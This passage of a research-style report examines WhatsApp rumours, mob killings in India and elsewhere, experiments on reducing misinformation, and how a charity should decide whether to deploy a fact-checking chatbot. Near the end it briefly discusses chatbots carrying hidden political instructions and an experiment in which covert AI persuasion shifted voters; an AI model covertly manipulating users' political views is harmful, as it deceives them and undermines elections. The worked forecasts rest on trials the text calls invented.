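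The full groups received 113 posts a day on average, only seven of them from officials. Their members saw far more messages, yet were more likely to look at each one. Researchers who sent each person the party's messages separately would have concluded that the campaign had no effect.

AI experiments that show one participant one AI-written message may understate what the message would do in a lively group, where other members repeat it, or overstate it if other members would have contradicted it. The Tamil Nadu results don't show which would happen to a rumour in a family group, because members of the party groups probably didn't know one another. Everyone in the Tamil Nadu experiment had also clicked on an invitation to a political group, and only 49% of those offered an invitation did so.

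### Paying people to use WhatsApp less

If groups carry both news and rumours, using WhatsApp less should cut exposure to both. Two experiments have tested this. Ventura and colleagues ran the first with more than 700 WhatsApp users in Brazil before the 2022 presidential election. They paid randomly chosen participants to turn off automatic downloads of images, videos and audio for three weeks, and not to open any that arrived. They didn't ask anyone to give up the app because people there rely on it for work and family.

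Afterwards, participants looked at four true and four false headlines from the campaign. People in the treatment group remembered seeing fewer of the false ones (by 0.38 standard deviations) and slightly fewer of the true ones. They were no better at judging which headlines were true, and neither their political polarisation nor their well-being changed detectably.

An additional analysis suggests that the average combines two opposite effects. People who had been receiving political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at spotting false rumours, while people who rarely received any became worse. If that pattern is real, the average effect in another country would depend on how many people there get political content through WhatsApp, which a survey could measure. The researchers describe the study as low-powered, so the finding needs to be replicated.

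The same team and others repeated the experiment before the 2024 elections in Brazil, India and South Africa, and added a second treatment that limited the time people spent on WhatsApp. Each treatment lasted four weeks. *Deactivation Experiments* (Ventura and Tucker, 2025) reports that 2,426 people enrolled and 2,220 finished (653 in India, 742 in South Africa and 825 in Brazil). The abstract of *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* and the University of Maryland's *GEIS Affiliates Awarded Best Paper in Political Behavior at MPSA* give the WhatsApp limit as 10 minutes a day, but the researchers' slides from April and June 2025 give it as 5. Anyone repeating the treatment should check the study's full protocol, since 5 minutes a day is a considerably stricter limit.

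The results resembled the first experiment's in most ways. People saw less misinformation and fewer uncivil political discussions, but they also kept up less well with political news. They did not become better at telling true from false, and their political attitudes did not shift. Well-being, however, improved this time, particularly among people who replaced WhatsApp with offline activities. The second experiment was larger and longer, with a stronger treatment, so the different well-being result isn't evidence of a difference between countries.

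The abstract reports only combined results for the three countries. If the researchers divided each country's participants evenly between the two treatments and a control group, the margin of error would be about 0.19 standard deviations for an effect in India and about 0.25 for the difference between India and Brazil. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about the three countries combined than evidence that they respond alike.

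Ventura and Tucker point out that several experiments on public feeds changed what people saw but not their political attitudes. Some paid Americans and French people to leave Facebook or Instagram, and another removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Their agreement is useful evidence that this finding holds across quite different media systems, though Carney cites an earlier American experiment in which leaving Facebook for a month reduced both political polarisation and knowledge of the news.

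All these experiments changed what scattered individuals saw while their contacts carried on as before, so they estimate the effect of one person using WhatsApp less. If a whole village used it less, fewer people would forward rumours, and even villagers who changed nothing would receive fewer of them. The experiments also measured political attitudes over a few weeks, so they offer little evidence on whether someone who never sees a story about kidnappers is less likely to join a crowd.

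### How much of the content is made with AI

Experiments with AI-made images or messages measure how one exposure affects one person. The effect on a whole population also depends on how many people the material reaches.

AI-made content was rare at first in Indian messaging groups. Garimella, in *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, checked more than 2,000 viral items that circulated in Uttar Pradesh between August and October 2023 and found fewer than a dozen made with AI. For the 2024 general election, Chauchard and Garimella (2026) estimate in *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections* that at least 1.1% of the images in donated messages were AI-made. Many people had expected a flood of deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, video or audio of real people, but most of the AI-made images were greetings, devotional pictures and patriotic art. Chauchard and Garimella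 argue that people who wanted to deceive had cheaper and more persuasive methods, such as crudely edited or mislabelled footage.

Those counts are now out of date, because image and video generators have improved a great deal since 2024. Chowdhury (2026) reports in *BOOM Annual Report 2025* that the Indian fact-checking outlet BOOM debunked 219 AI-made items in 2025, or 20.5% of its 1,067 fact-checks, up from 108, or 8.35%, in 2024. The share rose faster than the number of items because BOOM published fewer fact-checks overall.

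The one-fifth figure covers what one newsroom chose to check, on any platform, so it isn't the share of false content on WhatsApp that is AI-made. BOOM classed 78 of the 219 items as "AI slop", which people mass-produce so that ranking software will promote it, and WhatsApp has no such software. Users can still forward these items from other apps, though, and the sharp rise makes the 1.1% a poor estimate for 2026. These counts are also weak evidence about AI-written text. Garimella found none in 2023, but noted that this might be because reviewers can't easily recognise it.

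AI is also becoming a participant in chats. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, offers an assistant called Meta AI, and *Creating Group Rules with AI* (2026) asked group administrators whether they would let it read their groups' messages to suggest rules. Administrators of large, formal groups for work or study would allow limited access if the company addressed their privacy concerns. Several were uncomfortable deciding for their members and wanted each member to be able to give and withdraw consent. Almost all strongly opposed sharing messages about political views or health, or private details such as home addresses.

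The charity would probably meet similar objections if it put its own chatbot into village groups to answer the rumour in front of everyone. Correcting the rumour publicly would also differ from the treatment the American team tested, since a villager who sees a chatbot correct her uncle in front of others may take his side. The charity can run a chatbot on WhatsApp only if Meta's terms for outside developers allow it. Meta can change these terms, so the charity should read the current version before it builds anything.

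### Do tools from rich countries misfit these settings?

Badrinathan, who studies misinformation in India with the political scientist Simon Chauchard, told Masih that there was no reason to expect that what works in the United States or Europe would automatically work in India. Tips, fact-checks and chatbots are meant to help people judge a claim by its content. But in India, Badrinathan said, claims travel through families, caste groups and local WhatsApp groups, often offline, and people believe or share them partly because of who sent them. Even if a tool improves someone's judgement of a claim, it doesn't make it easier to contradict a relative who shared it.

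Ventura (2025), in the slides for *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, also describes differences in institutions. Citing a review by Blair and colleagues (2023), Ventura notes that poorer countries have fewer fact-checking agencies and fewer studies of corrections. Platforms moderate less there, independent media are weaker, and people depend more on social media and informal networks for news. A tip such as "check other sources" helps less where there are few good sources to check.

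The argument gives reasons to expect smaller effects, but it doesn't show that every tool from a rich country will fail. The fact-checking chatbot reduced willingness to share false claims about as much in India as in the United States and Singapore. The participants were online volunteers, though, so this result is only weak evidence against Badrinathan's view.

Two experiments in Bihar, a poor state in northern India, give a better test. In the first, Badrinathan (2021) tried a short media-literacy session, which didn't work. Taken alone, this result fits the idea that media literacy, which researchers had developed and tested mostly in the West, doesn't suit places like Bihar.

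Badrinathan and Chauchard then worked with two other researchers to test a much longer version, a school course, in a randomised trial with more than 13,500 students in 583 villages. The *American Political Science Review* published the results in 2025. The lessons covered reasoning, science and health and avoided party politics. They used activities such as a role-play in which one student acted as a parent sharing a false story and another corrected it. Students who took the course shared less misinformation and relied more on trustworthy sources, and the effects were still present four months later.

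Both experiments took place in Bihar, so a national or regional trait can't explain why teaching people to judge information failed in one and worked in the other. The reason for the difference is harder to establish because the experiments differed in several ways at once. The second had many lessons instead of one, taught school pupils and used a different format. The researchers also ran it through Jeevika, a government-affiliated body well known in Bihar, and parents told them that trust in Jeevika was a big reason they sent their children.

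Badrinathan's argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion for the charity than "Western tools don't work in India". A single short conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot is more like the session that failed than the course that worked. If the course worked because people trusted its organiser, the charity might do better by offering the chatbot through a body like Jeevika, and it could test this by randomly varying which name appears on the offer. If the course worked because of repetition, a familiar name would not be enough.

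The trial also found a useful form of interference. Parents of students who took the course were better at telling true information from false, although nobody had taught them. Badrinathan thinks the students discussed the lessons at home. A trial that tested only students would have missed this benefit. Badrinathan co-wrote the study, so her account is naturally favourable. Her interview also gives no effect sizes, so we can't tell from it whether the parents improved enough to affect how rumours spread. But the charity could still copy the role-play. Its chatbot could help a villager rehearse what to say to the relative who sent the story, which the American team never tried.

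## What the record of WhatsApp rumour killings can and cannot show

The charity worries about the kidnapping story because mobs in India have killed people over stories like it. None of the experiments on tips, chatbots or time spent on WhatsApp measured violence, so learning what drives the attacks requires studying the attacks themselves. Journalists documented many of them in 2017 and 2018. Their reports show that the danger is real, but they are much weaker evidence of what caused the killings or what would prevent them.

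### Strangers taken for kidnappers

In May 2017, mobs in Jharkhand, a state in eastern India, killed seven men in two attacks on the same day after rumours about child kidnappers. Attacks became far more frequent the following spring. In June 2018, hundreds of people in Karbi Anglong, a district of Assam in the north-east, killed two friends, Nilotpal Das and Abijeet Nath, according to BuzzFeed News' *Vicious Rumors Spread Like Wildfire On WhatsApp*. The men had stopped in a village to ask for directions. On 1 July, a crowd in Rainpada, a village in the Dhule district of Maharashtra, killed five men. Global Voices (2018), an international network of citizen journalists, reports that the crowd also threatened to set fire to police officers.

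The BBC's *Social media rumours in India* traces one video behind several deaths. In it, a man on a motorbike appears to snatch a child from the street, and accompanying messages placed the crime in Bangalore. The clip came from a safety film made by a child welfare group in Pakistan. In the original, the rider brings the child back and holds up a sign about how easily a child can be kidnapped in Karachi. Somebody cut that ending, an edit that didn't require AI, and mobs killed an estimated 10 people after the shortened version spread.

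The victims also included Sukanta Chakrabarty, whom the north-eastern Indian state of Tripura had sent round its villages to tell people that the rumours were false. Four young men took him for a kidnapper and killed him, according to The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates. This matters for the charity because its pilot would send strangers into villages to ask questions about kidnapped children.

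No official body kept a tally of the killings, according to an article published by the Pulitzer Center, so news organisations made their own. The data journalism outlet IndiaSpend compiled one from news reports, and the fact-checking site Boomlive (2018) published it.

| Count | Period | Deaths | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | Two years to July 2018 | At least 31 | 23, all fatal |
| IndiaSpend | January 2017 to early July 2018 | 33 | 69, fatal or not |
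| BuzzFeed News | From May 2018 | 29 | At least 16 |
| Global Voices | From 2014 | At least 34 | Not given |

The totals are similar partly by chance, since the counts cover different periods and use different definitions. BuzzFeed News included only cases in which officials blamed misinformation. IndiaSpend's yearly figures, 11 deaths in 2017 and 24 in 2018, add up to 35, which doesn't match the total given in the same article.

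The BBC published the most detail about its method. Its journalists searched more than 30 million English-language news articles from February 2014 to July 2018 for keywords and narrowed the results to 6,000 incidents. They then checked each against at least two further sources, normally a news website and a wire agency. This makes the BBC's count of 31 deaths reliable as a minimum. The search could easily have missed an attack that only a Hindi or Assamese newspaper covered, and the analysis left out non-fatal attacks.

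### The app, or the society that uses it

The best evidence that WhatsApp contributed to the attacks is their timing. IndiaSpend found only one attack over child-kidnapping rumours before 2017, in 2012, and then 69 in 18 months. The mobile operator Jio began giving away data in late 2016, and smartphones were spreading into the countryside. WhatsApp can deliver an alarming video to thousands of people within hours, from senders they trust, so it is a plausible cause of the rise.

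Other things changed in those years too, including press attention. An attack that would once have got a paragraph in a local newspaper could become national news in 2018, when editors were looking for "WhatsApp lynchings". Some of the rise may therefore be a rise in reporting, although the press is unlikely to have overlooked dozens of attacks a year before then.

An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues against blaming WhatsApp. It cites an analysis that attributed 34 attacks on alleged kidnappers to social media, 24 to WhatsApp, 10 to suspicion and 6 to rumours that spread in other ways. If the WhatsApp cases are among the 34, about a third of the attacks did not involve social media; if they are separate, about a fifth did not. Either way, most of the recorded attacks involved social media, but some did not.

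The most thorough attempt to explain the violence is *WhatsApp vigilantes* (2019), by Banaji, Bhat and colleagues at the London School of Economics. Between November 2018 and August 2019, they interviewed experts in four large states (Karnataka, Maharashtra, Madhya Pradesh and Uttar Pradesh), ran focus groups with users who differed in class, age, literacy and politics, and analysed forwarded messages. They found that people spread most of the misinformation behind mob violence out of prejudice and ideology, and that ignorance or inexperience with technology mattered less. Technologically literate Hindu men of the upper and middle castes were more likely to share hateful material about minorities than women, people from lower castes and poorly connected rural users.

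Banaji and colleagues made an exception to this finding for rumours about child snatchers and organ thieves, though many people quote it as if it covered all the killings. Much of the violence they studied targeted Muslims and Dalits (people at the bottom of the caste hierarchy), whom mobs accused of killing or smuggling cows. The researchers found that people forwarded the rumours about child snatchers and organ thieves because they mistrusted strangers in general and strongly trusted the sender and the group. Some thought it their civic duty to pass on a warning, and others wanted to be the local expert. The researchers saw no clear pattern in the caste or religion of the victims of these rumours, though the BBC describes many as foreign visitors or members of ostracised groups.

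The study gives the charity two reasons to rethink its plan. First, the charity has treated digital inexperience as the main obstacle because the chatbot helped inexperienced users least, but the people who forward the story may be confident users who trust their group. Second, advice to check another source can backfire. Banaji and colleagues found that the same false stories and stereotypes often appeared on WhatsApp and in mainstream news, so a careful user could find a false story apparently confirmed on television.

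WhatsApp funded the study through one of 20 research awards. The conclusion that society matters more than the app suits the company, so it deserves close scrutiny. But the report also holds WhatsApp partly responsible for the deaths and recommends limiting users to forwarding a message to one group at a time, penalising the sharing of misinformation, and fast-tracking reports about kidnapping rumours.

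The design is a bigger limitation than the funding. Focus groups can reveal the reasons people give for forwarding messages, but people may not admit to their less flattering reasons. The focus groups also can't show how much each cause contributes to violence, because the researchers did not compare villages where mobs formed with similar villages where none did.

Weak policing is another possible explanation. The day after the five killings in Rainpada, a crowd in Malegaon, a town in the same state, attacked four men over a similar rumour, and the police got the men away alive. But a town usually has police nearby and a remote village may not, so the two cases illustrate this explanation but don't test it.

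These explanations are compatible. A killing may require an app that can spread a rumour across a district in an afternoon, enough mistrust of strangers for people to act on it, and no police to stop the attack before someone dies. If all three are necessary, removing any one of them would prevent killings, and it makes little sense to ask which is the "real" cause. The charity's chatbot would try to weaken belief in the rumour, which would not directly change any of the three.

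### What WhatsApp changed

The Indian government demanded that WhatsApp take immediate action. According to the Commonwealth Round Table, a journal on Commonwealth affairs, the company replied that it couldn't interfere with message content without compromising encryption. Instead, in July 2018 WhatsApp began labelling forwarded messages and limiting Indian users to forwarding a message to five chats at a time, compared with 20 in other countries. It extended the five-chat limit to everyone in January 2019, and in April 2020 it reduced the limit to one chat for messages that had already been forwarded many times.

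WhatsApp has said that the earlier limits cut forwarding by 25% worldwide and that the 2020 limit cut the spread of highly forwarded messages by 70%. Only the company has the data to check this. The figures cover messages of every kind, so they don't show whether rumours about kidnappers fell by more or less than festival greetings did.

The record cannot show whether the limits prevented any killings. WhatsApp introduced them at the peak of the violence, when killings were likely to fall anyway, since extreme months are usually followed by more ordinary ones. State governments and police acted at the same time. Tripura cut mobile internet services for two days, police in Hyderabad marched with residents and warned people over loudspeakers, and Karnataka set up centres to monitor social media. Any or all of these measures could have caused a fall in killings after July 2018, or it could have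 happened without them.

The six months when India had a stricter forwarding limit than other countries come closest to an experiment. Researchers with WhatsApp's data could compare how much forwarding changed in India and elsewhere, but they couldn't do the same for killings, because most countries had too few for a decline to be detectable.

### Rumours that led to nothing

The BBC's count includes only cases in which somebody died. That is appropriate for counting deaths, but it makes their cause hard to identify, because the journalists had no reason to record villages where the same video arrived and nothing happened. There must have been a great many such villages, since WhatsApp had 200 million users in India and the video from Karachi led to about 10 deaths.

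Suppose that researchers could trace a rumour to 10,000 villages and found attacks in 20 of them. To tell whether the rumour was dangerous, they would also need to count attacks in 10,000 similar villages that it never reached. If mobs attacked strangers in two of those, the rumour multiplied the risk by ten. If mobs attacked strangers in 20, the rumour made no difference, and people may have mentioned it afterwards to explain what they had done. Of these numbers, the press record provides only the 20 villages that had both the rumour and an attack.

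That comparison would test the effect of the rumour. To test the effect of the app, researchers need places where people use WhatsApp just as much but such attacks are rare. India has some. The BBC found deaths in 12 of the 29 states India had at the time, and verified no killing of this kind in the other 17. Researchers could ask whether those 17 had fewer rumours, better policing or less coverage in the English-language press. To compare countries, they would need to count attacks in the same way in, say, Brazil, where WhatsApp is just as much a part of daily life.

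Researchers also need a record from before smartphones. IndiaSpend recorded a single attack in 2012, and a search of online news finds little about earlier decades, though such killings did happen then. In 1982, a crowd in Calcutta killed 17 members of the Ananda Marga, a Hindu religious movement, amid rumours that its members kidnapped children, although the movement blames the communists who then governed the state. The Hindu–Muslim riots and caste violence that Banaji and colleagues describe also long predate WhatsApp. If historians searched local newspapers and police files and found a steady rate of killings over kidnapping rumours since the 1980s, the case against the app would be much weaker.

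### Eight deaths per 100 million user-years

The BBC's count allows a rough calculation of how rare the killings were. A user-year is one person using WhatsApp for one year, so 200 million users over two years make 400 million user-years:

31 ÷ 400 million ≈ 7.75 deaths per 100 million user-years

A year-long trial with 10,000 participants covers 10,000 user-years, in which the expected number of deaths is

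10,000 × 7.75 ÷ 100 million ≈ 0.0008

The trial would have to run for about 1,300 years to expect one death. The true rate may well be higher, because the BBC's figure is a minimum and WhatsApp probably had fewer users at the start of the period. If the BBC found only one death in ten, the expected number would rise to 0.008. Twenty of the 23 attacks fell between April and July 2018, and at that pace the trial would expect about 0.004 deaths. None of these corrections brings the number anywhere near something a trial could measure. (The rate is also not a user's own risk of dying, since many of the victims were strangers whom the users took for kidnappers.)

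Assigning whole villages doesn't solve the problem. India has about 600,000 inhabited villages, and the BBC's 23 attacks come to 11.5 a year. Even if all of them had happened in villages, that would be one a year for every 52,000 villages. The school trial by Badrinathan, Chauchard and their colleagues in Bihar, which was very large for this field, covered 583 villages. The expected number of attacks in a trial of that size is about 0.01 a year.

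If a chatbot halved the number of attacks, researchers would need about 47 attacks in the control group and 23 in the treatment group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the effect. At the BBC's rate, that would take about 800 million user-years in each group. Researchers would have to split all 200 million Indian users in half and wait eight years.

A belief experiment therefore provides very little evidence about killings, whatever its result. If each of the BBC's 23 mobs had 200 members, then 4,600 people joined one in 400 million user-years, or about one user in 87,000 each year. Most trials of 10,000 people would include nobody who was going to join a mob that year, so the average effect on belief would reflect only people who were not going to join one. A chatbot with no average effect could still dissuade the few people who would have joined a mob. A 10-point drop in average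 belief could come entirely from people who would have stayed at home. A killing also requires a stranger to arrive, a crowd to gather and the police to be absent or overwhelmed, and a questionnaire about a rumour measures none of these.

The charity could measure behaviour closer to the violence, such as whether people forward a warning or phone the police about a stranger. It would still have to argue that changing this behaviour prevents attacks. The record from 2017 and 2018 can't support that argument because it includes no places where people behaved differently.

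### The Southport riots

Rumours have led to violence in England as well as in India, so the danger is not confined to poor countries with low trust and private messaging. On 29 July 2024, a teenager killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, a seaside town in the north-west. False posts soon spread online claiming that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker who had arrived by boat, and they gave him an invented name. The next evening a crowd attacked a mosque in the town. Riots followed in towns and cities across England and in Northern Ireland, and crowds tried to burn hotels that housed asylum seekers in Rotherham and Tamworth.

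As in India, the rumour concerned harm to children and blamed an outsider, and people who already feared or disliked outsiders acted on it. But this rumour spread in a country with high literacy, a strong press and many fact-checkers. It also spread largely on public feeds, so the forwarding limits that WhatsApp introduced after the Indian killings would have done little to slow it.

The correction also came quickly, on 1 August, when a judge allowed the press to name the attacker, who had been born in Cardiff. Some of the worst violence came later, including the attack on the hotel in Rotherham on 4 August. That the riots continued after the correction is a reason to doubt that a fact-checking chatbot would stop a mob. Most likely, the false name gave many rioters an occasion to act on hostility they already felt, which is close to what Banaji and colleagues concluded about attacks on minorities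 in India.

The rioters in England killed nobody, so a count of deaths like the BBC's would record none there and miss riots that led to more than a thousand arrests. Policing may partly explain the difference in deaths, because the British police could send thousands of trained officers to the riots within days. Comparing one English summer with two Indian years can't establish that, and people remember both Southport and Rainpada because rumours there led to violence.

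### An ambulance in Transylvania

AI-made images and audio could make such rumours more convincing, and at least one attack in 2026 followed a rumour spread partly with AI-made material. On 8 August, an ambulance crew stopped in Recea-Cristur, a village in Cluj County, Romania, to ask residents for directions to a patient's address. Soon afterwards, as the crew was taking the patient to hospital, two cars deliberately blocked the ambulance, according to *Seven Romanians placed in detention after attacking an ambulance in Cluj County* (Dumitrescu, 2026). The attackers used axes, clubs and stones. The driver suffered an eye injury that the hospital expected to take three months to heal, but drove the 30 kilometres to Cluj-Napoca, and the patient arrived safely. *Fake News on TikTok Leads Transylvanian Villagers To Attack Ambulance* (Bernama, 2026) reports that a court remanded six men and a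 woman in custody for 30 days.

The attackers apparently believed a story on TikTok about a black ambulance that steals children. *Uite cât de simplu poți afla dacă un clip de pe TikTok* (Udrea, 2026) reports that Romania's interior ministry marked posts telling this story as false, and that some of the posts contained AI-generated material. In one viral clip, the ambulance has the number plate "B 666 AMB" at the front and a different one at the back. *В Румъния нападнаха линейка по фалшив сигнал с изкуствен интелект* (2026), in the Bulgarian newspaper Duma, cites Romanian media as saying that the video behind the attack had been made or altered with AI and carried no label. It adds that nobody has established that anyone told the villagers this ambulance was the one in the story.

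It is well documented that the attack happened and that AI-made clips were among the posts about the black ambulance. It is much less certain whether the attackers saw one of those clips, or whether they would have stayed at home without it. When told that no such ambulance exists, one person interviewed in Digi24's *Campanie Digi 24* (2026) answered that they had seen it on TikTok. That suggests video mattered, but not that AI-made video mattered more than any other kind. The OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Sparks Violent Attack on Ambulance Crew in Romania* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, calls the AI's role pivotal. An AI system wrote that assessment from news coverage, so it adds no independent evidence.

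The rumour's history is a reason to doubt simple accounts of the cause. Digi24 dates the legend to the 1970s, and Bernama reports that in 2018 somebody beat a woman who was taking books to Romanian villages in a decommissioned ambulance. Convincing AI video did not exist until years later. Bernama also reports that Romania's poorer communities have long had an extreme distrust of government agencies. Romanian politicians have nevertheless drawn firm conclusions about the cause. Dan, in *The "ambulance" case brings back the need for a law against disinformation*, reports that ministers called for a law against disinformation, while the mayor of Cluj-Napoca asked for digital education and tighter control of algorithms.

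AI-made material can also appear after violence instead of causing it. In December 2025, a mob in the Mymensingh district of Bangladesh killed Deepu Chandra Das, a young Hindu man, after rumours that he had committed blasphemy. A video then spread of a Hindu man begging for help in front of a burning building and saying that he would be killed in the same way. Factly's *This video of a Bangladeshi Hindu man seeking protection is AI-generated* identified it as a fake. The video played no part in the killing, though Banaji and colleagues warn that images shared after an attack often lead to more fear and violence. To find out what AI contributed to an attack, researchers therefore need to establish when each clip appeared and who had seen it. In a private group, that may be possible only if members hand over their messages.

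## Deciding whether to rely on the finding, limit it or test again

The charity should set the smallest effect that would justify a launch before it looks at any forecast, because otherwise it may choose a threshold that the forecast already meets. Suppose each conversation costs $3 in model fees and staff time, and the charity would pay $1 to lower belief by one point. A conversation then has to lower belief by at least 3 points.

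It can then compare the threshold with the range of effects it expects in the villages and reach one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | What earns it | Mistake it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Use the size | The people, treatment, outcome and delay match closely, and the effect has barely varied between the countries tested | Paying for a benefit that an unmeasured difference removes |
| Use only the direction | The sign was the same in varied trials, including some where researchers expected the weakest effect, and the decision needs only the sign | Launching something that works too weakly to matter |
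| Give a range | Someone can defend a limit on everything that differs, and the range rules out at least one option | Setting the limits too tight, or acting on the midpoint alone |
| Run a local trial | The range includes effects that call for different decisions, and an affordable trial would narrow it | Delaying a useful tool, or trusting a small, noisy trial too much |
| Decline to conclude | Nobody has measured this outcome or this kind of person, and no feasible trial could | Treating "we can't tell" as "it doesn't work" or "it's safe" |

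For example, the chatbot experiments on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland justify predicting only the direction of the effect in another democracy, not its size. A charity that draws no conclusion from them still has to decide whether to launch its project.

### Combining earlier trials with a local pilot

Based on the ten invented trials, the predicted effect in a new country is 4 points, with a standard deviation of 4.24 that includes both variation between countries and uncertainty about their average. Suppose the charity runs a pilot with interviewers the villagers already know. It recruits about 1,070 villagers who are willing to talk to the chatbot and randomly assigns half to discuss the kidnapping story and half to discuss cooking. Soon afterwards, belief is 1 point lower among those who discussed the story, with a standard error of 3.

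The pilot alone is compatible with anything from a 4.9-point rise in belief to a 6.9-point fall. Small pilots can be badly wrong. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) split a trial of cash payments for COVID-19 vaccination in rural Ghana into a pilot and a larger sample for checking the pilot's estimates. The higher payment lowered vaccination by 6.9 points in the pilot but raised it by 11.2 points in the larger sample, though that estimate was noisy too. Across the trial's three treatments, a forecast of no effect would have had a smaller typical error than the pilot (10.2 points against 11.9).

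The charity should therefore combine its pilot with the earlier trials, weighting each by one divided by the square of its uncertainty:

earlier trials: 1 ÷ 4.24² ≈ 0.056

pilot: 1 ÷ 3² ≈ 0.111

The pilot counts twice as much as the forecast from other countries. The combined estimate is

(0.056 × 4 + 0.111 × 1) ÷ (0.056 + 0.111) ≈ 2.0 points

and its standard deviation is

√(1 ÷ (0.056 + 0.111)) ≈ 2.45 points

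The 95% range is 2.0 ± 1.96 × 2.45, or from about −2.8 to 6.8 points. The threshold of 3 points is (3 − 2.0) ÷ 2.45 ≈ 0.41 standard deviations above the estimate, and about 34% of a bell curve lies beyond that, so the chatbot has about a one-in-three chance of being worth its cost. It also has about a one-in-five chance of increasing belief in the story.

Averaging the two results makes sense only if they could have come from the same place. Here they differ by 3 points, less than the gap of about 5.2 points, √(4.24² + 3²), that chance alone would typically produce. If the pilot had found a 12-point rise in belief, the gap would have been 16 points, and the charity should have looked for a cause, such as a mistranslated reply, before averaging.

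The forecast's standard deviation is also valid only if the villages resemble the ten countries, and they may not. If the charity nearly doubles the standard deviation, to 8 points, the combined estimate falls to 1.4 points and the chance of reaching 3 points falls to about 28%, but the decision would be the same.

### What another trial is worth

On these numbers, a launch would lose about $1 per conversation on average, since the charity expects 2 points and needs 3. But there is a one-in-three chance that the effect exceeds 3 points, in which case not launching would be a mistake. The average excess over 3 points across the whole bell curve, counting zero wherever the effect falls short, is about 0.56 points. Over the 100,000 planned conversations, that is worth $56,000. Further research on this decision can't be worth more, because even perfect knowledge of the effect would save only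 that much on average.

A real trial is worth less, about $43,000 by the same kind of calculation if its standard error is 1.5 points. It would need about 4,300 villagers and, at $8 an interview, would cost about $34,000, so it is worth running, though not by much. The charity can also work out beforehand which result would change its mind. It should launch if the new trial finds an effect of at least 3.4 points, because the combined estimate would then reach 3.

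How interviews are spread across villages can matter more than how many there are. When researchers assign whole villages, as the charity must do to study forwarding, people in the same village tend to give similar answers, so a tenth interview in one village adds little. In the Ghanaian data, Batistoni and colleagues calculated that spreading the same number of participants over all the villages, rather than 45, would cut the standard error by 31% to 41%, which is equivalent to measuring 2.7 times as many people.

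### Where to test next

Trials often take place wherever someone agrees to host them. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022) explains that this biases the overall estimate when the treatment works unusually well or badly in the places that agree. American education trials, for example, have over-represented large, urban, disadvantaged school districts. Choosing sites at random removes this bias, and drawing separately within groups of similar places (stratified sampling) also guarantees some variety. In a comparison funded by the US Institute of Education Sciences, random or balanced selection gave less biased results than convenience selection, even when many of the chosen sites refused.

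With only two or three trials, though, a random draw can easily pick similar places. Suppose the charity works in six districts where 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 80% of people are experienced internet users, and it can afford trials in two. If it drew the 25% and 30% districts, it would learn little about what happens in the 80% district. It could instead deliberately pick one district with a low share of experienced users and one with a high share. Three recent methods make that choice more systematic, each for a different purpose.

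Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues (2024), in *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem*, minimise the total distance between each place where a policy may be used and the nearest place with a trial. Distance here means the largest plausible difference between the effects in two places. If it grows in step with the gap in internet experience, the best pair is the 25% and 80% districts, with a total distance of

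15 + 5 + 0 + 5 + 15 + 0 = 40

compared with 80 for the 25% and 30% districts. The goal is to limit regret, which is what a decision-maker loses by adopting something harmful or rejecting something useful. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that their method keeps the worst-case regret as low as any fixed choice of sites can when effects may differ a lot between places relative to the trials' sampling error. When effects hardly differ, it's better to test wherever a trial would be most precise and pool the results.

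Egami and Lee (2026) look for sites that can be mixed to resemble the others. By that criterion alone, the best pair is the 10% and 80% districts, because a weighted average of the two can match any district in between. To match the 25% district, the 10% district gets a weight of 0.79 and the 80% district 0.21. The resulting forecast is right if the chatbot's effect changes in a straight line with experience, and wrong if it jumps at some level.

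*Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (Gechter, Hirano and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for choosing the sites whose results would most improve later decisions. It starts with a forecast for every site, based on a pilot, an economic model and the assumption that similar places have similar effects. By the charity's reweighted figures, the chatbot would lower belief by 8.4 points in the 80% district and 2.8 in the 10% district. A trial in the 80% district would rarely change what the charity does there, so the method would favour a district that resembles its neighbours and has a predicted effect close to 3 points.

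Methods for choosing study sites can pick different countries. When Montiel Olea and colleagues used theirs to choose six of the 15 European countries in a survey experiment on immigration, it picked Denmark, France, Ireland, Slovenia, Sweden and Switzerland. Only Denmark and Switzerland were also on Egami and Lee's list. The choice depends on which characteristics researchers measure and how heavily they weight each one. A researcher worried about one particular difference can use the method in *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025), which guards against a worst case that the researcher specifies in advance.

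It's unclear how much these ways of choosing test sites improve on random choice. For a mobile-banking programme in South Asia, Gechter and colleagues calculated that testing in one randomly chosen site would bring almost no benefit. But they judged the options by their own forecasts, which favours sites chosen using those forecasts, and under the random approach they applied the same recommendation to every site. In *AExGym* (2024), a set of benchmark tests, random choice did better than a standard optimal-design method at predicting the direction of effects in untested sites.

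The evidence is clearer against testing only where success looks likely. Gechter and colleagues found that naively applying results from the most promising sites could leave people worse off than running no experiment. In a newer summary, they add that evidence from unrepresentative places can cause large losses. If the charity can run two or three trials, it should choose districts that differ on the moderator it worries about most, drawing lots among similar districts. If it could afford dozens, stratified random sampling would be simpler.

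### When one mistake costs more than the other

If the charity launches a chatbot that has no effect, it wastes $3 per conversation and perhaps loses some of the villagers' goodwill. Wrongly dismissing a harm can cost far more. Suppose an election authority could audit popular chatbots for hidden political instructions for $1 million, and the audit would prevent $50 million of damage if someone were using such instructions to run a campaign. The audit is worth its cost if the chance of a campaign is above 1 ÷ 50, or 2%, so the authority can justify it without showing that a campaign is likely.

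The usual statistical test is badly suited to such decisions because it starts from the assumption of no effect. That puts the burden of proof on a charity that claims its tool works, which is reasonable, but it also puts the burden on anyone who suspects harm. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, covert persuasion shifted about one American voter in 100, and the margin of error reached 3.7. An authority in another country that read this as "no significant effect, so no danger" would be ignoring a shift large enough to decide a close election, before even allowing for differences between the countries. It should ask whether the data rule out a harm big enough to matter, and here they don't. (Precautions can do damage too. When Tripura cut mobile internet for two days to stop rumours, it also cut off anyone trying to correct them on WhatsApp.)

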